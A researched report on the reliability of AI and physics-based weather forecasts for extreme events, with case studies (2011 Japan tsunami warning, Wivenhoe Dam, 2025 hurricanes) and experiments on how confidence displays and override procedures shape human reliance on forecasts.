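Researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over 2020 as a whole, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times. But for record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage at short lead times.

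The AI models usually forecast hot records too cool and cold records too warm. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. If a town's July record is 38°C and a model rarely forecasts more than that, its forecast will be about one degree too low on a 39-degree day and four degrees too low on a 42-degree day. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compares this to "an implicit ceiling". Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) points out that forecasters who rely on such a model could issue a warning too late or not at all.

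The ceiling probably comes from how these models learn. Training fits a relationship between past weather and what followed it, and rewards average accuracy, so rare extremes have little influence. The data also don't determine what the model should predict for conditions more extreme than any it was trained on. A physics-based model, by contrast, uses the same equations at 42 degrees as at 38.

A global AI model can predict a local record if it has learned from similar weather elsewhere. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. They report that two AI models forecast the extreme rainfall in Dubai in 2024 up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the highest value in the training data for that region. But when researchers trained another AI model on data without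 any strong tropical cyclones, it struggled to forecast Category 5 storms.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. A duty meteorologist who checks one AI forecast against another may therefore learn very little from their agreement.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Testing forecasts only on days that broke a record can favour a model that exaggerates. A forecaster who adds three degrees to every forecast will look good on record-hot days and bad on all the others. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues were aware of this problem, and HRES still did better when they counted false alarms and when they looked only at cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record.

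Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with the same models and year in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They converted each forecast value into probabilities based on the weather that had tended to follow it, then scored those probabilities on all days. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records of temperature, wind, air pressure and rainfall at every lead time they considered.

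Both results can be right. If a model forecasts 36°C and the temperature reaches 39°C, the forecast is wrong but still useful to someone who knows that a 36°C forecast from this model often means a record. Biegert and colleagues measured how useful a forecast could be to a person with that knowledge. They fitted the correction to the same year they scored, so a real forecaster would do somewhat worse, and an operator who uses the uncorrected forecast could do much worse.

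The AI models in both studies give one value for each place and time. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Leonardo Olivetti, an outside researcher, calls them an "older generation". Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes from which forecasters can work out probabilities.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two probabilistic AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made up to five days ahead. They also tested a version of the ensemble with a simple statistical correction based on its errors in 2018 and 2019.

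| Forecast | Records hotter than every member of the ensemble | Records that occurred for each one the forecast implied, three days ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECMWF ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext2 | 9–17% | About 0.97 |

On days that broke a record, the average of the ECMWF ensemble had a typical error of 2.8 to 4.1 degrees, depending on the lead time. The other three had typical errors of 1.4 to 2.9 degrees.

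The uncorrected physics-based ensemble fits the fourth premise well. Temperatures in the hottest tenth of the historical range occurred 1.14 times as often as it predicted, and records occurred 1.48 times as often. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every ensemble member had forecast, even 12 hours ahead. The newer AI models did not become similarly biased as the heat became more extreme. Correcting the ensemble removed most of the missed records, although the corrected version predicted records too often. Weather services routinely make such corrections, so their forecasters may not see errors this large.

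The ranking depends partly on which estimate of past temperatures is treated as correct. One standard dataset contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and another contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI models did clearly better on the dataset that their developers had used to fine-tune them, and had mixed results on the other. They also did better when Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations. Even then, 50–52% of heat records were hotter than any forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's.

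For heat, the best AI models have probably caught up with physics-based models and may be ahead. A test of one variable in one year can't show the same for wind or rain. Messori and colleagues still judge physics-based models better at forecasting record-breaking events and the intensity of severe storms, but they excluded preprints, and almost all the record-breaking tests they found used the older kind of AI model. Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that Zhang and his colleague Sebastian Engelke are now testing the newer kind and suspect that it has similar limits.

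Operators may also have good reasons to prefer different models for the same storm. Messori and colleagues describe a study that applied the cost–loss rule to HRES and ECMWF's own AI model. HRES caught more of the extremes, which made it more valuable where protection was cheap compared with the damage, as closing a riverside road for a night might be. The AI model raised fewer false alarms, which made it more valuable where protection was expensive, as evacuating a city might be.

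### Hurricanes in 2025

The US National Hurricane Center first used AI weather models in its live forecasting in 2025. Its forecasters consult many models before writing an official forecast of a storm's track (its path) and intensity (its wind strength). *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with the models' forecasts.

The official track forecasts beat nearly every model except Google DeepMind's, which was slightly better in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours ahead and better in the eastern Pacific from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The official intensity forecasts for the Atlantic beat all the models at 12 and 96 hours ahead and were about as accurate as DeepMind's at other lead times.

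ECMWF's AI model predicted hurricane tracks better than its physics-based model but had essentially no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A forecaster who trusted its intensity forecasts because its track forecasts were good would have been badly misled about wind speed.

The centre's records contradict the fourth premise for track forecasts. Its track errors are smaller for stronger storms in forecasts up to five days ahead. They are also smaller when US coastal watches and warnings are in force. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute this to extra observations, such as those from aircraft that fly into the storm. People can therefore make a forecast more accurate by observing a dangerous storm more closely.

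The evidence on intensity supports the premise better. The 2025 Atlantic season had three Category 5 hurricanes and 23 episodes of rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Official intensity forecasts for 60 to 120 hours ahead had errors 40–50% larger than the average of the previous five years.

But these difficult cases are also where the forecasters improved most clearly on the models. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts correctly predicted more cases of rapid intensification than the model guidance did, and they scored better when false alarms were also counted. This is good evidence against the wider conclusion that oversight is weakest where it is most needed, at least in an office of specialists with days to work on each storm. A duty meteorologist handling a flash flood at night has much less help.

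Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots, which tied the record for an Atlantic landfall. The steering winds were weak, and the models disagreed widely about its track. Reinhart, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, reports that the official forecast four days ahead was off by only 11 nautical miles. Over the storm's life, DeepMind's model predicted the track as well as the official forecast or slightly better, and much better than the other individual models.

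The forecasters predicted intensity better than all the models up to four days ahead. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a tropical storm with 40-knot winds, they predicted 125 knots over Jamaica. That was 35 knots too low, but they later gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall.

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the AI models settled on Hurricane Melissa's likely track and intensity very early and gave forecasters valuable guidance. Relying on AI therefore probably helped, especially in forecasting the track. The size of the benefit cannot be measured, because nobody wrote a second official forecast without AI.

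Hogsett also says the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model, but the centre's own figures for 2025 show an exception. That exception may last. By 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model was again ahead of the other public models and the official track forecast, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). If it stays ahead, forecasters will need a good reason each time they depart from its track.

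### How forecasters decide what to trust

*Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 US National Weather Service forecasters. Each looked at a new AI product that predicted either severe hail or the type of storm. The forecasters thought aloud as they read about the product's training, accuracy and developers, and sorted each piece of information by whether it raised or lowered their trust. Cains and colleagues conclude that forecasters come to trust a product over time rather than automatically.

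Norwegian forecasters gave a similar account. *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with 50 duty forecasters in Tromsø, Bergen and Oslo between April 2024 and June 2025. The forecasters learned about a model mainly from their own experience on shift, and also from talking to colleagues. They placed notes on a board to show how well models forecast particular kinds of weather and how sure they were of that view. About 81% of the notes expressed confidence in the forecaster's own judgement, and 60% were negative about the models.

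The forecasters in Bergen and Oslo also wanted published scores, an explanation of the training data, and a trial of at least 6 to 12 months alongside the existing models before they would trust AI forecasts as much as physics-based ones. A year is long enough to show how a model performs in ordinary weather but usually too short to include a rare event. A storm expected once in 20 years has a 5% chance of occurring during a one-year trial. A model with an implicit ceiling on the temperatures it forecasts could easily pass the trial and then fail in the first record heatwave.

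The forecasters seem to have understood this, because they also asked for case studies of rare and extreme weather. One wanted to look up how models had performed in similar situations. That would help with the problem Biegert and colleagues identified, since forecasters could learn when the temperature has tended to reach 39 degrees after a model forecast 36.

These answers suggest that forecasters do not simply defer to computer output. But the interviews and workshops recorded attitudes, and neither team counted how often forecasters accepted a bad forecast or rejected a good one.

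### Japan's first tsunami forecast

At 2:46 p.m. on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. The Japan Meteorological Agency aims to warn the coast within about three minutes, before it can measure the wave. Its system therefore estimated the earthquake's size and looked up tsunami heights in a library of simulations.

The first estimate of the magnitude was 7.9, which was 1.1 too low. An earthquake's energy grows by a factor of about 10^(1.5 × *d*) when its magnitude rises by *d*, so the real earthquake released roughly 45 times as much energy as the estimate implied. The table shows the forecast heights for the three worst-hit prefectures.

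| Time of forecast | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2:49 p.m. | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| 3:14 p.m. | 10 m or more | 6 m | 6 m |
| About 3:30 p.m. | 10 m or more | 10 m or more | 10 m or more |

The agency raised its forecast at 3:14 because buoys off the coast showed the sea rising sharply. Large waves were then only minutes from parts of Iwate, and power cuts kept many people from hearing the new figures.

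The agency later accepted that its first forecast had contributed to delays in evacuation. Some people heard "3 metres", thought of their town's higher sea wall and concluded they were safe. An early report that the first wave was only 0.2 metres high may have reassured others.

The size of this effect is uncertain. In a government survey of 870 survivors, 57% left immediately after the shaking, 31% finished something else first, and 11% left only when the wave was close. The survey could not include the people who died, who may have been more likely to have stayed. People also stayed to look for relatives or because earlier tsunamis had been small. No similar town received an accurate first forecast for comparison.

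At 2:49, the agency's duty staff had little evidence that this estimate was wrong. A more reliable method for magnitude needed about 15 minutes, and it failed that afternoon because the shaking exceeded the range of the instruments in Japan. But seismologists already knew that the fast method underestimates the largest earthquakes. The staff could not have known how high the tsunami would be, but the agency could have decided in advance not to give a precise figure when the estimated magnitude approached the most the fast method could reliably measure.

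The only independent evidence people on the coast had was that the shaking had been violent and had lasted for minutes. That was a good reason to leave at once, but few people could have worked out from it that 3 metres should have been 10. Someone who believed the figure was therefore not necessarily showing automation bias, since it came from the national authority with no indication of how wrong it might be.

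The agency changed its warnings in March 2013. If an earthquake may be larger than magnitude 8 and the first estimate is unreliable, the agency now bases its first warning on the largest earthquake expected in that area. It describes the tsunami as "huge" or "high" instead of giving a height in metres, and gives figures once it has a better estimate. When early waves are much smaller than the forecast, the agency says only that it is still observing them, without giving their height.

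The new wording doesn't make the first estimate more accurate, but it removes the number that people compared with the height of their sea walls. It also makes false alarms more likely, because the earthquake will sometimes be smaller than assumed. By the cost–loss rule, the extra false alarms are worth accepting where evacuating takes an afternoon and staying could be fatal.

### Wivenhoe Dam

The operators of Wivenhoe Dam in Queensland were accused of giving too little weight to forecasts during heavy rain in January 2011. The dam, upstream of Brisbane, stores drinking water and keeps space above it to hold back floods. Four engineers decided how much water to release as the dam filled. They had official forecasts of the next day's rainfall over the catchment, but based their decisions mainly on rain that had already fallen.

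On 11 January, the lake rose so high that the engineers had to increase the release to about 7,500 cubic metres a second to protect the dam itself. The river flooded thousands of properties in Brisbane and Ipswich and peaked in central Brisbane on 13 January. Flood victims argued that the engineers should have used the rainfall forecasts to release more water earlier.

Queensland's Floods Commission of Inquiry found that the engineers had breached the dam's operating manual in how they chose between release strategies, but its expert hydrologist concluded that they had come close to the best result the manual allowed. In 2019, Justice Robert Beech-Jones of the Supreme Court of New South Wales held that the engineers had been negligent, partly because the manual required them to take forecast rain into account. In 2021, the New South Wales Court of Appeal overturned the finding against Seqwater,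 the dam's operator. The other two defendants, SunWater and the State of Queensland, had already agreed to settle.

The appeal court decided whether the claimants had proved negligence by Seqwater. Its ruling did not establish that the engineers had given the forecasts the right weight, which depends on what they could have known before the worst of the rain.

They knew that more rain was likely, but not how much would fall or whether it would fall above the dam. Forecasts of this kind were often wrong about both, which is a reason to give them less weight but not to ignore them. A calculation that includes only rain on the ground is itself a forecast of no further rain, and in the middle of a storm it will nearly always be too low. If forecasts of 100 millimetres had been followed by 60 on average, the best single figure to use would have been 60.

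Using the forecasts would also have had drawbacks. Larger releases close bridges and can flood homes downstream, and the engineers could not have recovered the water if the rain had missed the catchment. Releasing an extra 1,000 cubic metres a second for a whole day would have freed about 86 million cubic metres, or about 6% of the dam's roughly 1.45 billion cubic metres of flood storage. To make a large difference, the engineers would have had to release much more water or start several days earlier, when the forecasts were less reliable.

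The engineers' doubts about the forecasts were therefore reasonable, but in their main calculation they treated an uncertain amount of rain as zero. They would have had a better basis for their decision if the dam's operator had compared past forecasts with the rain that followed and worked out beforehand how much extra water to release for each level of forecast rainfall.

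## Displays of confidence and uncertainty

The engineers at Wivenhoe Dam had rainfall forecasts but no agreed way to act on uncertain ones, so they left forecast rain out of their main calculation. Displaying a forecast's uncertainty gives operators an option between accepting the forecast and ignoring it. This could reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, because operators could concentrate their checks on the least certain forecasts.

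### What a display can show

Road crews salt a road when they expect it to freeze. *Decision Guidance with Probabilistic Road Forecasts* (Odbert and Shapland, 2018) uses the example of a forecast surface temperature of 1.5°C. A crew given only that figure would not salt, but the road could still fall below zero. The table compares two invented nights with this forecast. The typical error (the standard deviation) is half a degree on the settled night and two degrees on the changeable one.

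| What the display shows | Settled night | Changeable night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed accuracy figure | Usually within 2°C | Usually within 2°C |
| Confidence in tonight's forecast of no ice | 99.9% | 77% |
| Range with an 80% chance of being right | 0.9 to 2.1°C | −1.1 to 4.1°C |
| Chance of crossing the threshold of 0°C | 0.1% | 23% |

Unlike the fixed accuracy figure, the range gives the crew a reason to treat the two nights differently, but the crew still has to guess how much of the range matters.

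The confidence figure and the chance of ice contain the same information, yet they could lead to different decisions. Suppose salting costs $1,000 and an untreated icy road costs $6,000. By the cost–loss rule, the crew should salt whenever the chance of ice is above about 17%. They should therefore salt on a night with a 23% chance of ice, but a crew that sees "77% confident of no ice" could easily stay at home. For a decision like this, it seems safer to show the chance of ice.

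### Calibration and the Brier score

All of these figures can be wrong. To check whether stated probabilities are calibrated, a forecasting office can group its past forecasts by the chance they gave and count how often the event happened. Here are 100 invented nights:

| Stated chance of ice | Nights | Nights with ice | Observed frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
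| 90% | 30 | 21 | 70% |

This forecast is overconfident at both low and high probabilities. Ice formed on 30% of the nights when it was forecast to be unlikely, and did not form on 30% of the nights when it was forecast to be nearly certain.

The Brier score combines such errors into one number. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all nights, where *p* is the stated probability of ice and *o* is 1 if ice formed and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and only a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0. The forecast in the table scores 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50% every night. If the office replaced its 10%, 50% and 90% with the observed 30%, 50% and 70%, the score would fall to about 0.22.

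Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Ice formed on 46 of the 100 nights, so a forecast of 46% every night would have been perfectly calibrated, but no crew could have used it to decide when to salt. Its Brier score would have been 0.248, barely better than the overconfident forecast's.

Calibration gives operators a better idea of when to doubt a model, but leaves the model about as accurate as before. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict rain from Australian weather records, then adjusted its probabilities to match past frequencies. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from about 9 percentage points to less than 1, and its Brier score fell from 0.153 to 0.142. The share of days it predicted correctly barely changed, from 79.5% to 79.7%.

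### How overconfidence causes errors

An overconfident display can mislead even an operator who weighs evidence perfectly. The river forecaster with an unreliable gauge had good reason to think that a 95% forecast was still probably right after a high reading. But if forecasts displayed at 95% are right only 80% of the time, the odds of an error are 1 to 4 before the reading. The high reading multiplies them by ten, to 10 to 4, or a 71% chance. Trusting the displayed 95%, the forecaster still accepts the forecast, and in about seven cases out of ten this is a commission error. Telling the forecaster to be less biased wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the display.

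*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of displayed confidence on 126 people. Participants guessed whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI system's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for all three groups of 42, and only its confidence figures differed between them. People working without it were right about 65% of the time.

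| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Misuse of wrong advice | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 30% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 41% | 7.2 points |

Trust, agreement and decision quality followed different patterns in this experiment, although researchers often treat them as the same thing. The three groups gave the AI similar trust ratings, but their agreement with it rose steadily with the confidence shown, and their decisions were best at the middle level of confidence. A company that measured only agreement would have chosen the overconfident display, and one that relied on a trust questionnaire would have seen no difference between the displays.

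Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about the problem in advance and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. Recognition rose to 74%, and misuse fell to 32%. But these participants also rejected more of the AI's correct advice, and their accuracy gain of 8.0 points was not significantly better than before. They seem to have concluded that an AI with bad confidence figures must also give bad answers. Correcting the figures would be better than warning people about them.

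People can occasionally make more accurate decisions when an AI appears more confident than it should, according to research by Vodrahalli and others that Nizri and colleagues describe. This could happen wherever people reject too much good advice, because the exaggeration offsets their reluctance. Exaggerating confidence is risky in a control room, however, because incorrect forecasts would also appear more certain than they should.

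### Ice on the wings and on the roads

The most relevant test with professionals is Sarter and Schroeder's earlier simulator experiment on aircraft icing, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, in which 27 pilots flew 20 approaches each. Accurate information from an icing aid helped pilots, but those given wrong information did worse than pilots who had no aid.

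McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tried to reduce this harm. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots flew 28 approaches each in a moving simulator, using a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice. McGuirl and Sarter told one group only how reliable the aid was overall, and showed the other group continual updates of the aid's confidence in its own performance.

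Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The reversals suggest that they kept checking after acting on the advice. Manzey's students, by contrast, sometimes opened a contradictory reading without taking it in.

The experiment had no group that worked without an aid, so it doesn't establish whether confidence information removes all the harm of wrong advice. Pilots also find out quickly whether a response to ice is working and can usually try another, but a grid dispatcher who declines to start a power station may not learn of the mistake until it is too late to reverse the decision.

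Salting roads is more like a dispatcher's decision, because the crew has to act before the cold arrives. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), participants played the manager of a company that treats a town's roads. Joslyn's conference abstract, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, describes three experiments with 120 rounds, in which only some participants received uncertainty estimates.

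People given the uncertainty estimates made better decisions, and forecast errors harmed their decisions less. In severe weather, people often need to take precautions against something that probably won't happen, and forecasters fear that admitting uncertainty will make them more reluctant to act. The result counters that fear, at least for this task.

The participants were not road managers, and some people may gain nothing even when the average improves. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds accepts that probabilities improve decisions but considers it unclear whether everyone can use them equally well. An employer would need to know this before giving everyone on a shift the same display.

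### The wind-power games

The International Energy Agency's wind forecasting group created a game based on a similar decision in the power industry. Turbines shut down in winds of around 25 metres per second, so a storm can cut an offshore wind farm's output from full power to nothing. Players had to decide whether to sell all of the next day's output in advance or only half.

| Amount sold | Payoff if the farm shuts down | Payoff if it keeps running |
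| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −5,000 | 5,000 |
| Half | 0 | 2,500 |

If *p* is the chance of a shutdown, selling everything earns 5,000 − 10,000*p* on average and selling half earns 2,500 − 2,500*p*, so selling half earns more when *p* is above one-third. Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Giebel (2022), in *Behavioural decision-making Experiments in weather-driven Energy Systems*, point out that ordinary forecasts gave players no information about *p*.

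For each case, players first made a decision using three power forecasts and one wind-speed line. They then saw bands summarising 75 forecasts and could change their decision. The bands made the chance of a shutdown fairly easy to estimate. If the line with 60% of the forecasts below it was above 25 metres per second, about 40% of the forecasts were high enough to indicate a shutdown, and the player should sell half. This is only a rough guide, because gusts can shut turbines down at lower average speeds.

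Möhrlen and Fleischhut (2020) report in *Forecast Games and Experiments Initiative* that the game's roughly 120 players earned slightly more, made more correct decisions and made fewer risky ones with probabilistic forecasts than with ordinary ones. Players changed their decision in 18% of cases, and 91% of players did so at least once. The two best players earned €27,500 with the probabilistic forecasts, while the best result with the ordinary ones was €25,000.

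Players' results were also more alike with probabilistic forecasts. The spread of the middle half of the scores was 33% smaller (Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues, 2022, *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty*). This consistency would be useful in a control room, where the response to a storm shouldn't depend on who is on shift.

However, this is weak evidence of better decisions. Players always saw the probabilistic forecast second, so they had more time to think as well as more information. The order could also have hidden some of the benefit, since people tend to stick to a decision they have made. The players were anonymous, so nobody knows how many of them worked in the power industry. Möhrlen and Fleischhut call it a first game and not yet a structured experiment.

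The second game had a better design, in which each player made 20 decisions with ordinary forecasts and 20 with probabilistic ones, in random order, and received feedback after each. It was still open to players in 2022, and the accounts from that year include no comparison of the scores.

*Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experience* (Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Bessa, 2021) describes a case in the first game in which the uncertainty bands were narrow. Players expected the turbines to keep running, took the risk and were wrong. They might have made the same choice without the bands, but the narrow range would have given them more reason to feel safe.

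### Knowing when to doubt, but not what to do

A confidence display can change people's behaviour in the intended way and still fail to improve their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online participants to predict from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, first making their own prediction and then choosing between it and an AI model's. Some participants also saw the model's confidence, which was well calibrated and expressed as the number of times out of ten that the model would be right about similar people.

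Participants who saw the model's confidence chose its prediction more often when that confidence was above 80%. When confidence was below 60%, they seemed to choose the prediction slightly less often than participants who didn't see the confidence. Those participants relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. But showing confidence made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final predictions.

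Participants alone were right about 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, which was more accurate at every level of confidence. When its confidence was low, the case was usually hard for people too, so replacing its prediction with their own didn't help. When its confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so displaying the confidence could prevent few mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that displaying confidence would help more if people had information the model lacked. They did give some participants one such fact, the person's marital status, but it made little difference.

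Operators have options that these participants didn't. A dispatcher who sees that a demand forecast is uncertain can hold more reserve, call the load forecasting group or wait for the next model run, instead of having to produce a better forecast alone. The experiment therefore probably understates how much a confidence display could help in a control room. It does show that displaying low confidence is of little use to an operator who has no better information and no safer action to take.

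### Recent experiments on AI confidence

People can learn to correct for an overconfident display if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 online participants an AI's answer to a visual puzzle and its confidence in that answer, and asked whether the answer was right. The puzzle had no real solution, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. Participants found out after each of the 50 rounds whether they had judged correctly.

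With an overconfident AI, participants judged correctly in 55% of the first ten rounds and 87% of the last ten, about as good as the 86% that another group reached with the standard display. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, participants reached only 69%, and 44% of them never learned the pattern well.

Most participants in the city-photograph experiment failed to notice overconfidence, and lack of feedback is the most likely reason. Li and Steyvers's participants saw about 25 wrong answers in roughly nine minutes. The operator in the earlier checking example would see one storm failure a year and would need 25 years to see as many. Operators could learn from a forecast's errors to discount its overconfidence about ordinary demand, but they could hardly do so for extreme demand.

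Correcting the confidence figures may not change behaviour much either. Nizri and colleagues gave 150 people rain forecasts for 20 days and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people decided whether to approve loans. Calibrating the model didn't change participants' trust in it and had no clear effect on how closely their decisions followed its predictions. This isn't surprising for the rain forecasts, since 20 days is a short time to notice that a 9-point error has gone.

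Decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers distorted the calibrated figures. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher, so the researchers shifted the figures toward 0% or 100% to compensate. If people treat a stated 90% as 80%, for example, the display shows 90% when the real chance is 80%. Trust ratings still didn't change. Closer agreement with the predictions doesn't prove that the decisions were better. In infrastructure, the distorted figure would mislead anyone who compared it with a cost–loss threshold.

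Other experiments differ on how much attention people pay to an AI's confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on answering questions with AI, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. The paper also cites medical research in which showing the AI's confidence improved diagnoses.

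An AI's conclusion may matter as much as its confidence. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested how people responded to AI verdicts, given at five levels of confidence, on whether statements were true or deceptive. As the title indicates, people wrongly rejected confident verdicts that someone was lying.

Showing people a fixed accuracy figure for an AI doesn't ensure that they rely on it enough either. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answers. If the AI was about as accurate in the experiment as it had been before, they would have been right far more often by always following it. They were less likely to switch when they were more confident in their own answer.

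None of these recent experiments tested infrastructure operators. The evidence that confidence displays improve decisions is strongest for responding to ice in flight, where pilots could see the effect of their actions and try something else, and for repeated precautions with known costs, such as salting a road. The wind game provides weaker evidence that the displays help with selling power before a storm. Whether they would help operators choose which plants to start, or when to issue a flood warning, can so far only be inferred by analogy.

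### Time pressure and unfamiliar conditions

Interpreting a screen full of percentiles takes time that operators may not have, but much of the thinking can be done in advance. A road authority can work out its 17% threshold in summer, so that the crew only has to compare two numbers on a winter night. The format also matters. In an experiment with students choosing between temperature outcomes, those who saw the uncertainty in a graph answered faster than those who saw it in a table.

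Showing the probability beside the threshold lets a crew see the difference between 18% and 80%, and takes up little more space than showing only "Salt" or "Don't salt". Showing only the instruction would turn the forecast back into a command, and in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment wrong information did the most harm when the aid displayed commands.

The control software can be a bigger obstacle to using probabilistic forecasts than the operator's limited time. Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues explain that energy management systems can only work with single values. An operator may therefore see a range on one screen and have to enter one number on another.

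A model's confidence is least reliable in conditions that are new to it. Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Giebel warn that purely statistical methods can predict only what their data already contain. Physics-based ensembles can also be overconfident. In 2022, about two-fifths of heat records exceeded every forecast in ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble.

Good average calibration can hide overconfidence in rare conditions. Suppose a forecast shows 90% confidence on each of 1,000 days and is right on 900 of them, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If 30 of those days were stormy and it was right on only 18 of them, the operator saw 90% confidence in every storm while the forecast's accuracy in storms was 60%. The overall accuracy was still 90% because the forecast was right on 91% of the other 970 days.

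Forecasting offices should check calibration separately for severe conditions, though they will have few cases. Even with 30 stormy days, an observed accuracy of 60% is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 40% to 80%. For conditions outside the training data, there may be no cases at all.

When today's temperature or rainfall is beyond anything in the forecasting software's training data, the display should omit the confidence figure, which would be misleading. The software can often detect these conditions and could show a warning instead, much as Japan's tsunami warnings now omit the predicted wave height when the first estimate of a huge earthquake's magnitude is unreliable. A dispatcher who saw "outside past experience" beside a demand forecast would have a reason to call a specialist or hold more reserve, which a false 90% confidence figure would not give.

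## Override procedures

A dispatcher who sees "outside past experience" beside a demand forecast still has to decide whether to override it, and the control room's procedure can make that decision easy or hard. Four types of procedure are common, and many control rooms combine them.

| Design | What the operator has to do | If the operator does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept by default, edit if needed | Notice an error unprompted, then correct it | The forecast stands |
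| Judge first, then see the forecast | Make an unaided estimate, then decide how far to move | The forecast stays hidden |
| Approve with a stated reason | Examine each item and explain the decision | The action waits |
| Edit only within limits | Choose a direction and an amount up to a maximum | The forecast stands |

Accepting the forecast by default takes the least work, but nothing prompts the operator to look for an error. Asking operators to make their own forecast first produces an independent estimate, but it takes more time, and an operator whose estimate is poor may stick to it. When operators must give a reason for each override, they may fall into the habit of picking the same entry from a list. Limiting the size of overrides prevents wild edits, but it also prevents the large correction that a badly wrong forecast needs.

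Approving every item can be slow and discouraging. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every mark and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### Defaults and the work of changing them

Suppose correcting a forecast takes a dispatcher ten minutes and saves the grid company $300 on average. The company would want the correction, but the dispatcher does the work and gets none of the saving, so a tired dispatcher may leave the default forecast in place.

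A default is also the first number the operator sees. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) had people predict students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. People who saw a statistical model's forecasts first, and could change them freely, gave forecasts about 8 points from the model's on average, compared with about 19 points for people who didn't see them. Seeing the model's forecasts first mostly helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants, but it would presumably also draw people towards a bad forecast.

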